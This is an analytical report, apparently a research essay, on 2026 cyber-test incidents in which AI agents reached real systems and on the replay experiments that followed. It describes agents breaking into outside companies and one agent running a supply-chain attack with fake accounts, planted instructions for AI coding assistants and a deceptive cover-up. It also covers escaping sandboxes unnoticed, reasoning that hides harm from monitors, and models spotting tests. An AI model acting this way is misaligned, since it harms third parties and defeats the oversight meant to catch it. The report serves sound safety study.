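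For *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, Martin (2026) asked an Irregular spokesperson whether any other clients had been affected. The spokesperson said the investigation was continuing and declined to give details, but called the disclosed cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" and stressed that none involved a sandbox escape.

### Seven runs out of how many

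Rates calculated from these findings are misleading. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, and seven transcripts out of 481 million is about one in 69 million. Comparing the two would suggest that Claude's behavior improved almost 3,000-fold between July and September, even though Anthropic added a break-in to its record in that period.

The result is absurd because it lacks a suitable denominator, as METR's catalogue did. A run should count only if the connection was open, and probably only if the agent had also failed at its intended target and could reach a real system. Most of the 481 million transcripts don't come close to meeting these conditions, and many came from training or from tests unrelated to hacking. The 141,006 runs are a better starting point because Anthropic selected them for possible internet access, but it did this to decide where to look, not to count open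 connections. Even with an open connection, an agent that found its flag in the first hour had no reason to go anywhere else.

Anthropic's published totals don't show how often Opus 4.7 attacked the real business, because they omit how many times the test ran with the connection open. The four recorded attacks would be almost every run if Anthropic ran the test five times, but a tiny fraction if it ran the test 5,000 times. The four runs are also no evidence that Opus 4.7 is more dangerous than Mythos 5, which appears only once, because Opus 4.7 may have had more attempts at that test.

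Irregular gives its own rate, saying that incidents occurred in "fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations". If Irregular is counting runs, the six that Anthropic disclosed in July would alone imply more than 60,000 such simulations. Irregular does not define an advanced simulation, say how many of them had an open connection, or give the number of incidents. The Record noted that the post used words like "several" and "a handful" instead of a total.

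The number of incidents depends on what one counts. Irregular treats all the public disclosures as one underlying issue and "not materially separate incidents". Anthropic counts four incidents and seven runs, one of which put malicious code on 15 outside systems. Woodward replied to Irregular that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". Counting by root cause is useful for repairing the test environment, since there is one fault to fix, but estimating how models behave requires knowing how many agents encountered that fault and what each of them did.

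Even the numerator is only a minimum, as the January case showed. The counts do show that four Claude models of different ages attacked real organizations when a test made it possible, and that one of them did so in four separate runs of the same test. These cases justify checking every time that a connection meant to be closed is closed, but they are not enough to predict what the next model will do if it is open.

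Anthropic could probably produce a far more informative figure from its existing records. It would need to count the runs of these tests in which the connection was open and the agent had run out of legitimate options, then report how many of those agents left real systems alone. Both of its searches looked for signs of internet access, but the published results cover only the break-ins. They omit any model that reached the real internet, recognized that it was real and stopped.

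## Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Meta and Google

In UK AISI's July incident, 10 of 122 runs, or about one in twelve, contained actions against real people or organizations that the institute had not sanctioned. The institute had deliberately connected its agents to the internet, so it knows how many runs gave an agent the chance to act on real systems. Anthropic's counts don't include that total.

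### A connection left open on purpose

The evaluation ran from July 25 to July 28, 2026, and compared a new cyber range with an existing one. Seven models attempted the two ranges, each trying to find a target, such as protected data, on a simulated network. Virtual machines kept the models away from the institute's other systems, and the developers' classifiers were off.

No agent escaped its sandbox, tried to break out or tried to attack the institute, as UK AISI stresses. This is not very reassuring, since the agents already had the internet connection that an escape would have given them. OpenAI's agents had to get past a piece of software to go online, and Anthropic's had a connection although they were told in their prompts that they didn't. UK AISI gave its agents an open connection by design, but it acknowledges in its technical report, quoted by the legal news service Out-Law, that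 it had not "explicitly told" them what they must not do on the internet.

Willison (2026) was surprised that the institute had used no network sandboxing, and found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given this and the lack of classifiers. The open connection explains how the agents could reach strangers, but not why only a minority did, since 112 runs under the same arrangement produced no such action. Willison's surprise at the lack of sandboxing is easier to share, because the institute says it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. It therefore had the means to restrict the cyber ranges and had decided that realism was worth the risk.

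### The attack on an open-source project

The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions, most of them part of a sustained effort by one agent running Claude Mythos 5. The agent searched the open internet for terms related to the exercise and found a repository on GitHub, where programmers publish and review code. It mistook the repository for part of its task. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, coincidental matches in keywords and internet address records led it to treat two unconnected software developers as legitimate targets.

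Opus 4.7 had attacked a real business because of a single matching name, but the UK agent inferred a connection to its task from several weak clues. Checking invented names against real companies is sensible but would not have prevented this, because an agent that searches the whole internet for a connection to its task will probably find one.

The agent then attempted a supply-chain attack, inserting malicious code into software that other people trust and install. It proposed a change to the project, presented as a fix for a crash. It used a second account to pose as another programmer endorsing the change, and emailed both project maintainers under invented identities. It also planted hidden instructions for any AI coding assistant that might read the project's bug reports. One outside user who was suspicious of the code ran it in an isolated environment, which the agent was briefly able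 to access.

When someone warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it and edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It had its second account post a supporting comment and timed it so that "it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated", according to the summary of its reasoning that Willison reproduces. It also considered starting again under a new identity.

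That reasoning is good evidence that the agent meant to mislead whoever read the comment, but weaker evidence that it knew its readers were people. An agent that believed it was playing against scripted characters might plan the same trick, and the institute's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), reports that the model called the people it was attacking "personas". In August the institute described the evidence on this point as mixed. According to Scientific American, the institute still considered the sequence its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behavior against a real person without being told to.

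The maintainer refused the code. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, although it acknowledges some limited effects, and GitHub confirmed that some of the activity had broken its terms of service. The two organizations removed what the agents had left behind and notified the users involved. UK AISI says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on alert people rather than a technical barrier. A busier or more trusting maintainer might have approved the change, and anyone who then installed the software could have become a victim.

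One agent also left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used these. Because the agents had internet access, they could share information through a public website, as OpenAI's agents had done through the package store.

### A quick response to a late alert

The agent had used Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. On the morning of July 28, the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code change. They declared an incident, stopped all related evaluations and disabled internal access to the most capable models. Within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines.

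The institute's one-hour response compares well with the five and a half hours OpenAI's responders took to begin stopping runs on July 19. But that hour is counted from the alert, and the unsanctioned activity had begun on July 25, up to three days earlier. The published timeline of the most serious run alone covers 34.5 hours.

The alert was also partly luck, because the agent hid its traffic in a conspicuous way that general monitoring caught. If the agent had stayed on its ordinary connection, its visits to GitHub might have looked like the tool downloads that the designers expected. The institute says that live monitoring of the agents, which it lacked, could have caught the behavior sooner.

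Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) reports that security specialists at the Black Hat conference in August were surprised that AI companies lacked the controls to see such activity in real time. Their criticism applies equally to the UK AI Security Institute.

### How much the instructions explain

UK AISI attributes the behavior to several factors, including the agents' persistence, the difficulty of the task and the open connection. It also admits that in a number of runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to conclude that the range had no solution within the intended scope. The task was solvable, but the mistake would put the agent in much the same position as an OpenAI agent with an impossible task.

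The institute says the faulty prompt does not fully explain what happened, because in some runs an agent behaved the same way with correct instructions. The prompt may still have made the behavior much more likely. In its post, the institute does not say how many of the 10 runs had the faulty prompt, or how many of the other 112 did. Test design would account for much of the incident if the prompt was faulty in most of the 10 runs and few of the 112, but for far less if the proportions were similar.

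It is also hard to know how much the missing rules matter. Professional penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their systems, normally work under written terms that specify whether they may trick employees. Because deception can be a legitimate part of such tests, an agent with no instructions on the subject could reasonably conclude that it may deceive a fictional employee. Concluding that it may also deceive a stranger who maintains public software is a much larger step.

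The UK incident shows how Mythos 5 sometimes behaved when it had to set its own limits. It can't show that the agents would have broken a rule, because nobody gave them one. OpenAI's agents provide better evidence on that point, since many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope and did it anyway.

### Seven models under one setup

The UK data are most useful for comparing models, because the models worked in the same two ranges with the same open connection. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, but these counts exaggerate the difference because one agent took so many of the actions. Counting runs gives a better comparison.

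| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

These figures suggest that the likelihood of going out of scope depended on the model, since all the runs had an open connection and no rules. If Mythos 5 and Sol had been equally likely to go out of scope, a gap at least this wide would arise by chance only about 2% of the time.

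But that calculation assumes the runs were independent, and they were not. At least some later agents used accounts and materials that an earlier one had left on GitHub. If several of the nine Mythos 5 runs followed one agent's lead, they are closer to one decision that others copied than to nine separate decisions. The faulty prompts could also distort the comparison if Mythos 5 received more of them than Sol did, as could an uneven split between the two ranges.

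The other five models had fewer than nine runs each on average, which is too few to learn much about any one of them. A model as prone to this behavior as Mythos 5 would get through nine runs without an incident about one time in eight. But five such models would almost certainly have produced at least one incident in 44 runs, and these five produced none. So at least some of them were less prone to it than Mythos 5, but the counts can't show which.

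A clean run is also not necessarily evidence of good judgment. An agent that solved the range had no need to look elsewhere, and a weaker agent may have tried to open a GitHub account and failed.

The institute's follow-up study helps with some of these problems. Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios, each involving a security challenge in which earlier attempts had failed. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of its runs, compared with 7% for Sol. When Sol held back, it mostly wrote in its reasoning that an attack would be out of scope or harmful, while Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles. The difference therefore doesn't seem to come only from which runs happened to get the faulty prompt, or only from Sol being less able. But these were simulations, and the models sometimes suspected that they were.

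These results do not show that Sol is safe to leave on an open connection. In the same month, it took part in the attack on Hugging Face, where it was stuck on harder tasks and could read other agents' messages. Its rate of one bad run in 35 applies only to the conditions of the UK test.

### Meta's short statement

On August 5, the day after news of the UK incident, Meta confirmed that one of its models had also hacked another company during one of Irregular's cyber tests. In a statement to CNN quoted by Willison (2026), Meta's spokesperson blamed the model's internet access on "a misconfiguration by Irregular" and said the model had exploited a vulnerability in the other company. The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026) identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1.

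Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, a report for the US broadcaster NPR, called the statement very brief and vague. Meta did not name the company, and its reported comments don't specify when the break-in happened, what the model did with its access or how long it took anyone to notice. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was still investigating and would issue a full retrospective. The August statement alone shows that another developer has had such an incident, but it reveals almost nothing about how models behave, including whether this model treated the company as part of the exercise.

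Blaming Irregular did not satisfy Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026), which wrote to Meta that "misconfigurations" with testing partners were unacceptable when the stakes were so high, and called for federal standards on testing, containment and disclosure. The letter also refers to the models' "successful efforts" to gain unauthorized internet access, which doesn't fit Meta's account that the connection was already open. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) correctly attributed the Meta case to a configuration error. The senator's complaint is, if anything, stronger without the inaccuracy, since an open connection is easy to check for.

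### Google's three break-ins

Google confirmed on September 18 that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May, again during a capture-the-flag test run by Irregular. The Wall Street Journal had already reported the incidents. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that the model had to retrieve information from software belonging to a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. In one case it guessed passwords until it got in. In the other two it found credentials in a public repository and used them to enter protected systems.

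By this account, the model stopped once it realized that the companies were real. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that it also retrieved no information. If both points are right, Gemini behaved better than Opus 4.7, which recognized a real website and carried on. But Gemini still stopped late, after it had gotten in, and these brief accounts come without transcripts. Anthropic's research model had also stopped, though apparently that wasn't typical, and three cases without the number of runs behind them aren't enough to tell whether Gemini usually stopped.

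Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said that her team had contacted the affected organizations and worked with its testing partner to change the tests. Irregular said that it had notified all the relevant companies in late July. If so, Google learned of the break-ins two to three months after they happened and took about seven more weeks to confirm them publicly. TechSpot said in the headline of *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) that Google kept the matter quiet for months. That is fair only if Google knew before Irregular notified it, but seven weeks is still a long silence, given that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed similar incidents during that time.

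Sabin's report also suggests a possible cause of the misunderstanding that Anthropic and Irregular never explained, though it relies on only one unnamed source. Irregular told the Journal that the model was not supposed to have internet access. But the source told Sabin that Irregular and the AI companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for evaluations that were "typically internet-enabled". If such tests usually ran with a connection, the AI companies may have assumed it was closed while the people running the environment treated an open one as normal. The problem would then be a failure to agree on the design rather than a wrong setting, and a technician checking the environment against Irregular's usual practice might have found nothing wrong.

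### A Chinese model that looked up the answers

The US firm Frontier Security reported on August 6 that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had got past a sandbox during a cyber test and reached information outside it, according to The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment, researchers say*. The claim comes from Frontier Security, which ran the test, not from Moonshot.

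*Kimi K3也失控了…学霸AI逃离沙箱只为找答案* (衡宇, 2026), an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, gives a fuller account. The model examined its network settings, discovered that it could reach some websites, and found the answers on public sites such as GitHub. It did not attack anyone, and the main damage was to the validity of the test's score.

The sandbox was the default one in Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation software, and the institute and Frontier Security disagreed about who was at fault for the opening. A spokesperson for the institute called the firm's claims inaccurate and irresponsible, and said that users have to configure Inspect for their own needs. Frontier Security replied that it had used the default settings unchanged. These positions are compatible, since testers are responsible for checking that a sealed test is sealed, but some will rely on the default settings even when those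 leave a way out.

Frontier Security's chief executive, Yaron Singer, also argued that Kimi K3's use of the opening showed that it lacked safeguards other leading models usually have. The reported test is weak evidence for this, because it did not show that other models would leave the same opening unused. By August, models from three American developers had used open connections for much worse. The test is also weak evidence that Kimi K3 was restrained, since the model found what it needed on a public website and had no reason to break into anything. *While American AI Models Race to Commit Felonies* (2026), a Gizmodo article, makes it sound restrained by likening the American models to burglars and Kimi K3 to a student who notices that the teacher has left the exam answers on a table.

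### The incidents compared

Most of these incidents became known through a series of disclosures that began with a victim, Hugging Face, and continued through OpenAI and Anthropic to Irregular's other clients. Without Hugging Face's monitoring, Gemini's May break-ins might still be unknown. The main exception is the UK institute, which detected its own incident while the tests were running.

The table covers tests from 2026 whose setup is at least partly public. The last column gives the time from the first known outside activity until the tester or developer recognized it.

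| Test and model | Internet access intended? | What the prompt said | Way to outside systems | Who noticed | After how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early Mythos Preview (disclosed April) | Only a few services | To try to escape and message the researcher | Defeated a network limit | The researcher, from the model's email | Not stated |
| OpenAI, research model and GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | No, package store only | To exploit one specific flaw; other routes would fail | Unknown software flaw, then stolen credentials | Hugging Face first; OpenAI later traced it to its test | Nine days from the first command on Hugging Face's production servers |
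| Anthropic and Irregular, four Claude models (from January) | No | That this was a simulation without internet; no scope | Connection open by mistake | Anthropic, searching old records | About seven months for the January case; up to three or four for the others |
| OpenAI and Irregular, one model (disclosed after July) | No | That there was no internet access | Connection open by mistake | Irregular, after Anthropic's alert | Not stated |
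| Meta and Irregular, Muse Spark (disclosed August) | No | Not stated | Connection open by mistake | Not stated by Meta | Not stated |
| Google and Irregular, Gemini (May) | No, according to Irregular | To retrieve data from a fictional company | Connection open by mistake, then guessed or exposed credentials | Irregular notified the developers | Two to three months |
| UK AISI, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | Yes | No limits on internet use; in some runs, wrongly implied no permitted solution | Permitted connection, then fake accounts and deception | UK AISI's general security monitoring | Up to three days |
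| Frontier Security, Kimi K3 (disclosed August) | No, according to the firm | Not stated | Opening in the sandbox's network settings; no attack | Frontier Security | Not stated |

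## Experiments that replay the incidents

The tests behind these incidents differed in several ways at once. OpenAI's agents had unsolvable tasks, a guarded connection and each other's messages. Anthropic's agents were different models, worked alone and had a connection that was open by mistake. Nobody can work out from records like these how much any one difference mattered, but an experimenter can find out by changing one thing and keeping the rest the same. Between August and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI all published experiments of this kind on their own incidents.

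### Changing the setup and changing the model

An experimenter can measure how the setup affects behavior by keeping the same model and changing the setup, for instance by adding a sentence to the prompt. Swapping in another model while keeping the setup the same measures the effect of the model.

Evidence for one of these causes isn't evidence against the other, as Opus 4.7's attack on a real business shows. Anthropic restarted the model from its record of the attack. Opus 4.7 acted against the company's site in about 69% of replays when the record was unchanged, and in none when a note from the operator prohibited access. Anthropic also gave other models the record up to the moment when Opus 4.7 found the site. Claude Mythos 5.1, a newer model, declined to take the next step about 82% of the time, compared with 17% for Opus 4.7.

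Either a different instruction or a different model would therefore probably have prevented the attack. The note eliminated all of the attacks, and the newer model eliminated nearly four-fifths of them. These figures can't be shares of the blame, because they add up to far more than 100%. The attack needed both a model that would carry on and a setup that allowed it to.

The open connection was a cause in the same sense. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. That is almost certainly right, but the lack of isolation doesn't explain why one model would attack through an open connection when another usually wouldn't.

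### Restarting a recorded run

The Opus 4.7 figures come from resampling, which means restarting a model from a point in a recorded run, sometimes with the evidence changed. A model's output is partly random, so the same starting point can lead to different actions. Repeating the restart many times gives an estimate of how often each one occurs. In some experiments, Anthropic sampled only the next action. For longer replays, a Claude model wrote the replies that outside systems would have sent. Another model graded the results.

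| Model and starting point | Change to the record | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to publishing a malicious package | Signs of a real system, such as genuine certificate details | Acted outside the sandbox about 45% of the time, as it did without them |
| Mythos 5, same plan | A line stating that the host was live on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by the original route |
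| Mythos 5, near harmful actions | A reminder of scope immediately before | Stopped 90% of the time |
| Mythos 5, near harmful actions | The same reminder three turns earlier | Stopped 40% of the time |
| Opus 4.7, attacking the real business | A domain record showing a years-old company | Acted against the site in 67% of replays, compared with 69% unchanged |
| Opus 4.7, same attack | A banner on the site stating that access was not permitted | Acted against the site in 23%, mostly by only reading |
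| Research model, on seeing a real company's name | None | Stopped in 5.5% of replays |
| Research model, same point | A fictitious company name instead | Never stopped |

Signs that the system was real raised the share of replays in which Mythos 5 said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but its actions hardly changed. In one replay, it decided it was looking at either the real package index or a very complete simulation, and added "proceeding regardless". It gave up the plan only when a tool's output included an explicit statement that the system was real. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of replays. That is an improvement, but a model that is still looking for a fake registry could easily mistake another real system for one.

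None of the prompts in Anthropic's incidents set a scope, so the reminders are the closest test of whether one would have helped. Mythos 5 never stopped without a reminder, so even the 40% is a large improvement. The rapid decline is discouraging, though, because these runs lasted hundreds or thousands of actions, and a rule in the opening prompt would have been much further back than three turns. But Anthropic inserted its reminders when the model was already close to doing harm. A rule in place from the start might have kept it from heading toward harm, but the replays did not test this.

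Evidence that the company was real made no difference to Opus 4.7, because the model already believed it was. When Anthropic asked whether it had permission, it answered yes in 75% of samples, but when Anthropic asked who had given that permission, it said every time that it had no permission. The model could evidently reason about permission, but it raised the question unprompted in only 1.5% of replays.

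Järviniemi and colleagues ran a similar experiment at UK AISI on the other Mythos 5 incident, the attack on an open-source maintainer. A long run produces more text than a model can process at once, so the model periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary. The team took the summary from just before the model proposed its malicious change and added up to 16 clarifications, including that the maintainer had no real connection to the exercise, was out of scope and would suffer real consequences. A simulator replaced the internet.

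Even with all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays, counting any in which it only made preparations. About four clarifications were enough for it to usually answer, if asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. The team then added a separate section instructing the model not to attack, which stopped it in 22 of 25 replays.

In both studies, Mythos 5 responded much better to an order than to facts that should have led it to the same conclusion. Testers who expect a model to infer where the exercise ends are therefore relying on one of its weaker abilities.

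### Why the research model's decision to stop looked lucky

Anthropic restarted its internal research model from the point where it had originally recognized a real company's name and stopped its attack. Each replay ran for up to ten actions. In about 19 out of 20 replays, the model continued the attack even though the same name was in its context.

The stop was partly luck, but it also depended on the real name and on the model. The model never stopped when Anthropic replaced the name with a fictitious one, and it always stopped when Anthropic wrote into its reasoning that the situation was real. It was also more likely to stop than most of the models that Anthropic tried at the same point. Mythos 5.1 stopped about 14% of the time, Mythos 5 less than 1%, and the other six not at all.

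A low rate can add up over a long run. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100. But if a model that carries on once is likely to carry on again for the same reasons, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth, but in either case the attack on the company could continue for a long time.

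Letting the model quit worked much better. Anthropic restarted it from the point where its target had shut down, with new instructions that allowed it to end a broken task with a command, without penalty if it gave a valid reason. The model quit within four turns every time. When Anthropic restarted it from a later point, where it was reasoning about whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time. The large effect of this easy change suggests that the broken abort command in the Opus 4.6 incident may have mattered a great deal.

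### Other models in the same position

Anthropic also replayed the records with other models. At the point where Mythos 5 committed to publishing its package, Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of replays. Every other model held back more often, and Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 always did. In replays of the research model's record, however, Opus 5 almost never held back, while the older Opus 4.6 did about 85% of the time. A model's level of caution evidently varies from test to test.

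This method also makes the original model look worse. On each record, the model that had produced it was the least likely to hold back, or close to it, partly because Anthropic chose moments when that model had done something harmful. The other models were also continuing from reasoning that wasn't theirs, which they may reject more easily than their own. Anthropic warns that these replays do not reliably predict what the newer models would do in their own runs.

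### Rebuilding the task from the start

To see complete runs, Anthropic built a capture-the-flag task on a simulated internet, where the only solution lay outside the stated scope. The task combined features of Anthropic's own incidents and the UK incident. Anthropic counted runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting a backdoored package, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system.

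Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 did so 82% of the time, Opus 5 31% and Mythos 5.1 33%. All three faced the same scenario, which had no permitted solution, and the gap between Mythos 5 and the other two is far too large to be chance, so the difference is an effect of the model. The setups varied somewhat because an automated auditor, itself a model, responded to each model's actions and tried to draw out misbehavior. Anthropic therefore thinks the rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment, and the comparison between models is more informative than any single rate.

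The table also includes Anthropic's other models, a second Anthropic test in which a coding task required leaving a simulated sandbox, and the 100 scenarios from the UK study. The UK figures count only attempts to deliver malicious code to an outside party.

| Model | Severe harm in the rebuilt task | Attempted sandbox escape | Attempted delivery of malicious code (UK AISI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | Not tested |
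| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | Not tested |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | Not tested |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 60% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | Not tested |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0.3% |

Mythos 5 was the worst of these models in two of the three tests. Anthropic says it was also the worst in the sandbox test, but its own chart shows a higher rate for Sonnet 4.6. The two newer models improved greatly on Mythos 5 in the rebuilt task, but did no better than Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 scored only 22% in that task, yet it had broken into a real business in four separate runs, so a rate of around 30% is not very reassuring.

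The UK column also shows how much results depend on the choice of test. Mythos 5.1 did something severely harmful in a third of Anthropic's runs but tried to deliver malicious code in only one of 300 UK runs. Anthropic's broader definition of harm must explain some of the gap, since creating a fake identity was enough to count. The rest could come from differences in the auditor, the scenarios or how often the model identified them as tests.

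Finished models differ in size, data and much else, so comparing them can't show why they behave differently. Two of Anthropic's experiments give better evidence of the cause. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, with a message board and notes from other agents, none of Anthropic's eight production models attacked. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to be more willing to reward hack attacked in 38% of runs. This supports OpenAI's suggestion that rewards for unintended shortcuts contributed to its own incident, although the experiment used another company's model and far easier exploits.

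The other experiment tested exercises that reward a model for accepting that it cannot finish a task. Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few of these exercises and one without. It released the one without, partly because its staff found that version more usable and weak evidence suggested that the exercises made models lazy. It now calls that decision a mistake. Anthropic later resumed training from an intermediate copy of Mythos 5 and included more of these exercises. The resulting model's average score for biased reasoning was 2.8 on a ten-point scale where 1 is best, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Because both started from the same copy, this is fairly good evidence that the exercises helped, but the score measures how a model argued, not how much harm it did.

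### A hundredfold effect from the harness

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its scope during ExploitGym. OpenAI reports that replacing the light, generic prompts it uses for research models with a production harness and system prompt cut this rate by a factor of more than 100. It says the production prompt encourages a model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions.

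The direction of this result is easy to believe, given how well Claude models responded to plain instructions in replays, but its size is harder to judge. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and writes that the tendency "can drop" this much, which suggests a favorable case. It doesn't give the number of runs or the starting rate, and a fall from 50% to below 0.5% would mean something quite different for a tester than a fall from 1% to below 0.01%. The harness and the prompt also changed together, so it's unclear which one mattered. The report attributes the effect to the ChatGPT harness in one place and to the harness of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, in another.

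The size of an effect depends on which two setups or which two models the experimenter compares, so these results don't establish how much the setup matters relative to the model. OpenAI found a factor of 100 between two prompts, but one said little about limits and the other was written partly to enforce them. Two similar prompts would have shown a much smaller difference. In the rebuilt task, Mythos 5 did severe harm about two and a half times as often as Mythos 5.1. In the UK scenarios, the gap between the same two models was almost 200-fold, though that figure is very rough because it rests on a single case for Mythos 5.1.

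OpenAI's result also doesn't show that its models were free of fault. If a model behaves well under a careful prompt and badly under a vague one, its good behavior depends on people always writing careful prompts. A prompt that makes a model more cautious may also lower its score on capability tests.

### A replay is itself a simulation

A model in one of these experiments is correct when it writes that its surroundings are fake. This makes bad behavior harder to interpret, because a model may do things in a simulation that it would not do to real people.

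In Anthropic's rebuilt task, every run with severe harm included reasoning that some or all of the scenario was fake. In 76% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, the model appeared to regard the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the systems were real but decided that the people were bots or actors. Language models were playing the people, so that inference was fair if their messages read that way.

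The research model stopped in every replay when Anthropic wrote into its reasoning that the situation was real, and in none when Anthropic wrote that it was simulated. Its behavior in a simulation may therefore be a poor guide to what it does when it thinks the harm is real. For Mythos 5, however, realistic evidence changed what the model said much more than what it did.

I don't think a model's awareness of the simulation is a good reason to dismiss its bad behavior. In the original incidents, several models wrongly concluded that real systems were simulated. A model that is willing to do harm in what it takes to be a simulation is dangerous if it can't reliably tell simulations from real systems. The belief also occurs outside tests, and Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that models showed awareness of being in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic. They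 recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure, even when the model says that it is in a simulation.

Their results for GPT-6 Astra are the hardest to interpret. In 89% of runs, Astra said that its tool results were fabricated, and in 32% it tried to deliver malicious code. The team left Astra out of the main incident replay results because its awareness was too high for them to trust the conclusions.

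### Models that suspect a test of their conduct

A model's belief that the targets are fake is different from a belief that someone is checking its behavior. The second belief can make the model look better than it is, which is the more dangerous error for anyone deciding whether to release it.

In the UK scenarios, Mythos 5 mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test only 2% of the time. Later Anthropic models did so much more often and attacked much less. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether those models had become better behaved or better at recognizing the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents this as a disagreement between the institute and Anthropic, which credits changes in training for the improvement. Anthropic's evidence is the lower bias score after extra exercises, but it measured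 that score in simulated scenarios too, where a model that had learned to recognize tests might also do well.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reports on one of the institute's tests of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, a newer Anthropic model. The model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Some of these may have been passing remarks, and the model may not have believed it was being evaluated. The figure is still a serious problem for the method, because it leaves testers only about four runs in every 100 without the suspicion to compare with the rest.

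Counts of written suspicion may also be too low. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioral tests. The figure was higher in scenarios about resisting shutdown or working with great autonomy, where testers most need to see natural behavior. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Anthropic detected this unwritten suspicion in the model's internal activity. The 29% and the 96% come from different tests and methods, so they do not show a trend.

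A low rate of unprompted escapes also doesn't show that a model would fail if it tried. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's December findings, describes a test in which researchers asked models to leave a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs.

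### How far to trust the stated reasoning

Several of these findings depend on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Anthropic, which had relied heavily on such statements in July, tested them more carefully in September. It showed each tool output from the real incident, without the context, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly noted such signs in only about 1% of its actions. For the research model, the figures were 66% and 31%.

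Anthropic interprets this as biased reasoning. I think that is largely right, but the comparison makes the bias look bigger than it was, because the copies did not see the prompt's false statement about internet access. That statement had given the original model a legitimate reason to doubt that a website was real.

The UK study has better evidence of bias. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 clearly invalid arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. In 90% of its responses, Mythos 5 cited a file meant for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was fake, although many human programmers use such assistants. In 12%, it treated the year 2026 as a sign of a simulation. All 15 arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was fake, which would allow the attack to continue, whereas ordinary confusion should produce errors in both directions.

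Mythos 5's answers also depended on how Anthropic asked. It acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time when asked ordinary follow-up questions and 27% of the time when Anthropic promised that operators would not read the answer. When it admitted a small chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it usually withdrew the admission, and it stopped or limited its actions in only 7% of these cases. In one exchange, it lowered its estimate of the chance that the target was real from 5% to between 1% and 2% without new evidence, so it is hard to treat such estimates as reports of a settled belief.

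Sometimes the model stated that its actions had real consequences and carried on anyway. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* quotes a line from the real UK incident in which Mythos 5 concluded, "This is happening on real GitHub, so the consequences are genuine". One line of reasoning can't establish what the model believed throughout, but this one shows that the correct conclusion had occurred to it.

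Anthropic also measured how much such reasoning could mislead a monitor. In the PyPI incident, the monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions with the reasoning included and about half without it.

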